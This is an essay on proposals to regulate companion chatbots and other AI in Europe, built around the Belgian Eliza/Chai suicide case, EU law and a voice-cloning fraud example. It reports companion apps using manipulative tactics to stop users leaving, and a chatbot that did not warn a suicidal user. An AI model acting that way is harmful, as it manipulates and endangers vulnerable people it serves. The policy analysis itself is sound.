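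A company could run such a trial by giving a companion chatbot to some volunteers and not to others, then comparing their loneliness, sleep and time with friends over several months. But a drug keeps the same formula after approval, while a chatbot company can change its model every week, as Chai did when it retrained on recent conversations. A trial with 1,000 people would also almost certainly miss a serious harm that affects one user in 100,000. Medicines regulators have the same problem with rare harms and deal with it partly by collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Chatbot companies could do this more easily than drug makers, since many already store users' conversations.

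Others have since made the same demand. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also compares chatbots with drugs and calls for testing before deployment. Researchers in Dresden made the narrower proposal that chatbots offering therapy-like guidance should come under the rules for medical devices (TU Dresden, 2025). That would cover the riskiest products without requiring a clinical trial for every chatbot. But under EU law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company that sells "friendship" may therefore stay outside the rules even if its users treat the product as a therapist.

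No EU law requires a company to test a companion chatbot on users in this way before release. The AI Act does make developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess them for large-scale risks, but many companion apps run on smaller models that another company has adapted. Dewitte saw this gap in a 2023 draft of the law, which put duties on whoever built the underlying model but did not deal with the companies that turned it into a companion.

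### A leaflet instead of a system card

De Ketelaere proposed a plain-language leaflet for AI in her 2020 opinion piece for De Tijd. She said on the podcast that system cards do not serve the same purpose. When she asks an audience who has used ChatGPT, almost everyone raises a hand, but nobody has read its system card. She thinks reading it would make little difference, because people outside the field could not understand it.

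She does see a use for model cards, because writing one makes a developer think about the data, the guardrails and when a system starts to depart from its original purpose. But she complains that companies fill them with everything that could go wrong so that they can later answer an accusation with "sorry, it was in the model card".

The leaflet in a box of medicine tells patients how to notice that something is wrong and what to do about it, without explaining most of the chemistry. A leaflet for a companion chatbot might explain that no person is behind the replies and that the app may favour replies that keep the conversation going. It could also list signs of dependence. De Ketelaere has described one such sign in workers who no longer go to lunch with their colleagues because they would rather ask ChatGPT about their personal lives.

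Her point about liability is too strong for Europe. A warning can affect what a court thinks a user should have expected, but a company cannot escape liability to an injured consumer just by publishing a list of risks. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. It also bars companies from excluding this liability by contract. A system card may even hurt the company in court, since it is written evidence that the company knew of the danger.

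The leaflet she calls for has not become a legal requirement. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but that is only one of the things she wants the leaflet to say.

### Warnings in the chat and campaigns outside it

In the Lovens interview, De Ketelaere said Eliza should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word "suicide" came up. Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the case "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. Chai promised a warning within days.

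After that promise, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned four companion services and found that three of them, including Chai, did not direct users to sources of help when they detected self-harm in a user's messages. Chai was also not checking chatbot replies across all the models it used.

A trigger on a single word would not have been enough, because the sentence in Belga's headline contains nothing that a simple list of dangerous words would catch. Software that assesses the whole conversation can do better, though it will sometimes wrongly flag grief as danger. Stopping the chat may leave someone alone at the worst moment, so a referral to a helpline while the conversation continues could be safer. New York and California now require companion-chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services, but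 the AI Act has no such specific rule.

De Ketelaere wanted awareness campaigns to start with doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists. This makes sense given the Eliza case, since Pierre occasionally saw a psychiatrist, and a psychiatrist who knew about companion chatbots could have asked about them. She has since added schools and parents. Her example is Snapchat, which gave children a chatbot that was switched on automatically, so parents might not know it was there.

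The AI Act's article on AI literacy does little for these groups. As adopted in 2024, it required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure their own staff understood those systems. A family doctor whose patient talks to a chatbot every night, or that patient's parents, would learn nothing from it.

### The Safe AI Companion Collective and existing law

De Ketelaere does not think everything has to wait for new legislation. She asked on the podcast why the law would allow an AI to do something it forbids a human to do. The Safe AI Companion Collective puts this idea into practice and also informs the public about the risks. Dewitte explained that the AI Act was unfinished in 2023 and would not be enforced before 2026.

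In their privacy complaint of April 2023, Dewitte and De Ketelaere first had to establish that a Belgian authority could act against Chai, a Californian company. They argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied because Chai offered its service to people in Belgium and monitored their behaviour there. Chai had no European office, so Belgium did not need to leave the case to another country's regulator. Dewitte and De Ketelaere also pointed out that users' conversations can reveal who they are, and that Chai's privacy policy did not mention processing these conversations. They asked the authority's inspectors to find out what data the company collected and why.

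In the consumer complaint that followed in June, the Safe AI Companion Collective argued that the app was an unsafe product. Belgian law requires producers to ensure reasonable safety under foreseeable conditions of use. No safety standard for chatbots existed, so the collective relied on the European Commission's 2004 guidelines on dangerous consumer products and its 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. The ethics guidelines are weaker support because they are voluntary. Chai also advertised its chatbots as friends without adequately warning of sexual, violent or misleading replies, which the collective called a misleading trade practice. That argument did not depend on AI guidelines. The app was supposedly for people aged 17 and over, but younger children could use it freely.

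The members published both complaints with their evidence so that people in other countries could copy the method. They also worked out who does what in the industry, which a regulator has to establish before it can hold anyone responsible. The Safe AI Companion Collective's *Companionship without privacy* contrasts Inflection, which controlled everything from the language model to the app, with Chai, where several parties shared the work.

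Neither complaint appears to have led to a public decision in more than three years. De Ketelaere told Nevala that "any type of platform" of this sort breaks privacy and consumer law, but that claim is premature, because no Belgian authority is known to have found even Chai in breach.

The approach has had more success in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in 2023 and fined its maker five million euros in 2025. Dewitte was unimpressed by the block, because the age checks that followed were "window dressing" and the company brought back erotic role play for paying users. TIME's *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* reported that technology ethics organisations in the United States used consumer law against Replika, accusing it of deceptive marketing in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

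### Companion chatbots under the AI Act

In 2023 De Ketelaere asked the EU to move chatbots like Eliza from "acceptable risk" to "high risk" or "unacceptable". The AI Act bans a short list of practices and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job candidates or assess creditworthiness. Chatbots in general, including companion chatbots, have lighter transparency duties. Fraser objects that telling users they are talking to an AI is not enough, because people attribute human traits to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Most other consumer AI also falls outside the high-risk class, as the Centre for Future Generations noted in its comments on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act.

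A high-risk label would bring much of what she wants, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay changes little for companion chatbots, because most of them were never classed as high-risk.

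The ban on harmful manipulation matters more to her case. It has applied since 2 February 2025. *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (2024), a call for input from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with how to interpret it. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness.

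A company can dispute each of these conditions. In a 2025 study, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how companion apps reply when a user wants to leave. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), more than 37 per cent of those conversations contained at least one manipulative tactic, and Chai was among the companies studied. This is strong evidence of manipulation, but delaying one goodbye does not amount to significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such moments together were likely to hurt someone, and separate their effect from that person's other problems. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* likewise finds that imprecise definitions and gaps weaken the ban.

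BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) proposes to fix this by having the Act recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as psychological damage, even without physical harm. It also recommends stricter duties for the more immersive companions and a lighter burden of proof for victims.

Lawmakers have shown they can act against a particular kind of product. The same 2026 amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It deals directly with the deep nudes that the Belgian police warn about, but downloaded models will again be harder to police.

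All of this depends on enforcement, and De Ketelaere's keynote on "the Banality of Evil" ends with a call for regulators that are, in A-Speakers' words, "well-funded and well-staffed". The Australian findings support her, because eSafety could demand answers from the companies and learned things about Chai's safety checks that Belgian complainants could only guess at.

### A cloned voice asks for a payment

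Suppose an accountant at a Belgian firm gets a call on a Friday afternoon from someone who sounds like her director and asks her to pay 40,000 euros to a new supplier before the weekend. The caller is a fraudster who has cloned the director's voice from a recorded talk.

If he used a commercial service, the AI Act requires its maker to mark the sound as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. The mark might help investigators later, but it may not survive a telephone line, and the accountant has no software to detect it. Privacy law also applies, because a recording of the director's voice is personal data. The most useful check would be to make the speaker read out a random sentence before the service clones a voice, but the AI Act does not require this.

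Testing and leaflets, the safeguards De Ketelaere talks about most, would make little difference here because they protect the person using a tool. In this case that person is the fraudster, for whom the tool works as intended, and the accountant would not see the leaflet.

An awareness campaign could help her, especially if it led the firm to adopt a rule that nobody pays into a new account without calling the director back on a known number. Her bank also offers some protection, because since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account number. The check exposes a fraudster who passes off his account as a real supplier's, but not one who gives the account holder's true name.

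The fraudster can ignore the rest. The Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but disclosure would defeat his purpose, and the threat of prison for fraud has not deterred him. If he runs a downloaded model, he may also be able to remove the marking.

The usual objection to rules like those De Ketelaere wants is that honest developers pay for the testing and paperwork while criminals carry on. This is a serious objection in the case of fraud, and the costs fall hardest on small companies. It is less convincing for companion chatbots, because the companies she wants to restrain trade openly. Even with fraud, rules for lawful services can make a difference, because a criminal who cannot use an easy commercial tool has to find or run another one. It is unknown how many would give up instead.

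Lawful companies do not always comply willingly either. De Ketelaere told Nevala that the AI Act already had so many exclusions that people were looking more for ways around it than for ways to apply it correctly. She gave no examples, and most of the duties had not yet begun to apply. The Act does let developers argue that a system on the high-risk list performs only a narrow task and is therefore exempt from the duties. She said that nobody needs an AI Act to take responsibility, but an appeal to conscience does little against the commercial pressure she describes.
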